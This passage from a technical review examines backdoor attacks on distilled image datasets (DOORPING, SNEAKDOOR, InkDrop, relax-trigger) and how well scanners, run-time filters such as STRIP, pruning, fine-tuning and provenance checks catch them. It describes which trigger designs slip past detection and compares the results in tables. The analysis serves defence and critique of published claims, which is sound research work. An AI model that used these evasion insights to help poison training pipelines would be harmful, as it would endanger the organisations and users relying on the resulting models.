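Every DOORPING model that Liu and colleagues tested scored below 2, as did every SNEAKDOOR model that Yang and colleagues tested, although one reached 1.91. PIXEL, a later scanner that also reconstructs triggers, gave scores of up to 1.95 for both SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop. The papers don't list scores for clean models alongside these, so it is hard to say whether a lower threshold would catch the attacks or just raise false alarms.

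SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop change pictures from one class, each in a different way, so there may be no single patch for a scanner to find. DOORPING also evaded detection, which is more surprising because it uses the same patch on every picture. Perhaps the models were so inaccurate that small patches could make them assign pictures to any class, so the backdoored class didn't stand out.

ABS, another scanner, stimulates units inside the network and looks for one that produces the same label whatever the picture. It found no suspicious units in the DOORPING models, even though DOORPING tunes its trigger to activate one influential unit. The triggers that ABS reconstructed for SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop worked on 10% to 57% of pictures. Yang and colleagues describe the SNEAKDOOR scores as uniformly low, although they reach 57%.

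Other defences try to repair the model without first proving that it has a backdoor. RNP removes units that appear to carry one. With PDB, the defender plants a second backdoor during training, meant to override the attacker's. The next table gives results for SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop, again as success rate followed by clean accuracy. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time in these tests, and accuracy was between 53% and 66%.

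| Distilled set | SNEAKDOOR, RNP | SNEAKDOOR, PDB | InkDrop, RNP | InkDrop, PDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DM | 54.9 / 23.3 | 13.8 / 13.9 | 99.3 / 29.0 | 13.3 / 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, IDM | 28.7 / 44.2 | 41.9 / 31.9 | 58.7 / 24.1 | 52.7 / 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, DAM | 98.5 / 57.5 | 3.0 / 6.6 | 100 / 39.7 | 10.3 / 6.5 |
| STL10, DM | 6.3 / 27.9 | 4.3 / 47.2 | 100 / 46.4 | 10.0 / 9.4 |
| STL10, IDM | 58.9 / 48.9 | 0.4 / 26.5 | 63.3 / 30.2 | 90.0 / 16.6 |
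| STL10, DAM | 84.9 / 49.6 | 3.1 / 12.9 | 100 / 53.4 | 23.3 / 8.0 |

Many of the low attack success rates come from models that the defence left too inaccurate to be useful. Both datasets have ten classes, so a model with 6.6% accuracy does worse than random guessing, and its failure to respond to the trigger is little evidence that the defence works. PDB did best on STL10 with ordinary distribution matching, where it nearly eliminated SNEAKDOOR but lowered accuracy by about 13 points. The InkDrop paper says that its attack keeps a high success rate and competitive accuracy under all these defences, but its figures show that PDB left no model above 24% accuracy.

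Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture, known as adversarial perturbations, can fool a network even when nobody has tampered with its training data. SNEAKDOOR's generator learns its changes on a network trained on a clean distilled set, so some of the attack's success may come from this ordinary weakness. The poisoning also contributes, since the attack succeeds more often as the number of poisoned records rises. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing the same altered pictures on a model trained on a clean distilled set. Screening the distilled data could not detect the part of the attack that relies on the ordinary weakness.

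### Filtering inputs at run time

STRIP examines each picture as it reaches the finished model. It blends the picture with several clean ones and records the model's answers. An ordinary cat blended with a truck, a ship and a horse should get varied answers, while a picture with a strong trigger keeps getting the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variety by the average entropy over $n$ blends,

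$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c p_{ic}\log p_{ic},$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for blend $i$. It rejects pictures with a low $H$.

Liu and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 triggered and 2,000 clean pictures, with ten clean pictures for blending. They also tried two autoencoders that clean each picture before the model classifies it. The de-noising one learns to remove random noise. The de-trigger one learns to remove a particular trigger, so the defender must already know what the trigger looks like. These are the results for DOORPING on CIFAR-10:

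| Distillation and network | No defence | De-noising | De-trigger | Triggered pictures STRIP missed (%) | Clean pictures STRIP rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level, AlexNet | 99.9 / 63.5 | 0.0 / 26.4 | 14.5 / 19.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Two-level, ConvNet | 100 / 47.6 | 8.1 / 28.5 | 6.6 / 15.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 100 / 36.4 | 1.3 / 34.4 | 28.2 / 20.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
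| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 100 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 28.7 | 8.8 / 16.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

STRIP worked well in 14 of 16 combinations across the four datasets, missing at most 11% of triggered pictures. In the other two, both on FashionMNIST with gradient matching, it missed every triggered picture.

The de-noising autoencoder also worked better than Liu and colleagues conclude. With gradient matching on CIFAR-10, it almost eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy by about two points. They reject it for reducing accuracy too much, but the 19.1% accuracy they cite appears in their results for the de-trigger autoencoder. However, an attack success rate of zero counts against the de-noising results, because if a tenth of the triggered pictures already belong to the attacker's class, the model no longer recognises those pictures either.

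An attacker can weaken STRIP by using one of the earlier triggers that DOORPING produces. Liu and colleagues found one that STRIP missed 59.5% of the time and that fooled the model 76.7% of the time. They call this a decent attack, but the attacker needs the same picture to get past STRIP and fool the model. Based on these two figures, that could happen for anywhere between 36% and 60% of pictures. The lower end seems more likely, because STRIP tends to miss triggers that have only a weak effect on the model.

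STRIP reduced relax-trigger's success rate only from 42% to 36% on CIFAR-10 with 100 images, probably because blending dilutes a faint pattern spread over the whole picture more than it dilutes a solid square. The SNEAKDOOR and InkDrop papers report no test of STRIP, but the faint changes these attacks make might evade it for the same reason. Osmosis Distillation needs no trigger, so a filter designed to find triggers would not detect it.

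### Prevention without detection

Other measures make tampering harder or limit its effect, whether or not anyone can recognise a poisoned image. Which ones help depends on who is dishonest:

| Measure | Dishonest distillation service | Dishonest data provider | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling in-house | Stops it | No help | Stops it, as no file travels |
| Recomputing from an agreed seed | Exposes it | No help if the real data is poisoned | Exposes it |
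| Digital signature | No help | No help | Exposes it |
| Small trusted test set | Only if accuracy falls | Only if accuracy falls | Only if accuracy falls |
| Fine-tuning on trusted data | May weaken the backdoor | May weaken the backdoor | May weaken the backdoor |

Distilling in-house is the simplest option for an organisation that has the real data, and some methods, such as distribution matching, need little compute. But it doesn't protect the organisation if someone else has already poisoned the data, for instance with relax-trigger.

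RDM-DC, a 2023 method by Zheng and Li, makes distribution matching more resistant to poisoned records. Yang and colleagues cite it in their SNEAKDOOR paper but don't include it in their defence tests. The method helps only when the distiller is honest, because a dishonest one would not use it.

A customer could check a service's work by repeating the distillation with code and a random seed agreed in advance, then comparing the images. If the method handles classes separately, the customer could repeat the distillation for only some of them. But SNEAKDOOR poisons just one class, so checking three classes out of ten would catch it only 30% of the time.

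A better check might be for the service to save its progress after every step and for the recipient to repeat steps chosen at random. If the service cheated in a tenth of the steps, 30 checks would catch it about 96% of the time. Repeating single steps would also stop small rounding differences between computers from building up over a long run. Yang and colleagues recommend reproducible distillation in their SNEAKDOOR paper, but they don't test this kind of check. Repeating a step requires access to the real records, so a hospital that can't share them would need a trusted auditor to do the checking.

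A digital signature protects against Poisoned Distillation, the attack by an intermediary that Yang, Yan and colleagues describe. They point out that distilled sets are small enough to store on many devices, which gives an intruder more copies to tamper with. The recipient should therefore check the signature each time it trains on a stored copy, and it needs a reliable way to get the distiller's public key. Signatures are already routine for software. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where distilled sets come from, but again they don't test this. A signature also helps establish blame, because a distiller can't easily disown a poisoned set that it signed.

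A small trusted test set reveals only attacks that lower accuracy substantially. Poisoned Distillation lowered accuracy on one CIFAR-10 set from 54% to 35%. With 200 test photographs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a recipient who knew the expected accuracy would notice the drop. SNEAKDOOR lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points in the main comparison. The recipient would need about 2,400 photographs just to reduce the standard error to one point, and accuracy also varies between training runs.

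Of these measures, the attack papers directly tested only fine-tuning on trusted data. They used NAD, which fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and trains its inner layers to respond like those of a second, cleaner network. In Liu and colleagues' tests, each fine-tuned model gave every picture the same label. That looks more like a failed training run than a fair test, since a network should learn something from 2,500 real photographs.

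Chung and colleagues got very different results. NAD cut simple-trigger's success rate on the smaller GTSRB set to below 0.5% at every trigger size and raised accuracy from about 40% to 94%. It was less effective against relax-trigger, whose success rate fell from 42% to 22% on CIFAR-10 with 100 images. On the smaller GTSRB set, relax-trigger kept over 70% of its original success rate.

The jump to 94% suggests that by then the model had learned mostly from the trusted data. Liu and colleagues' set-up has the same problem, since the defender had 25 times as many real photographs as distilled images. A recipient with that much trusted data could train on it directly and would hardly need the distilled set.
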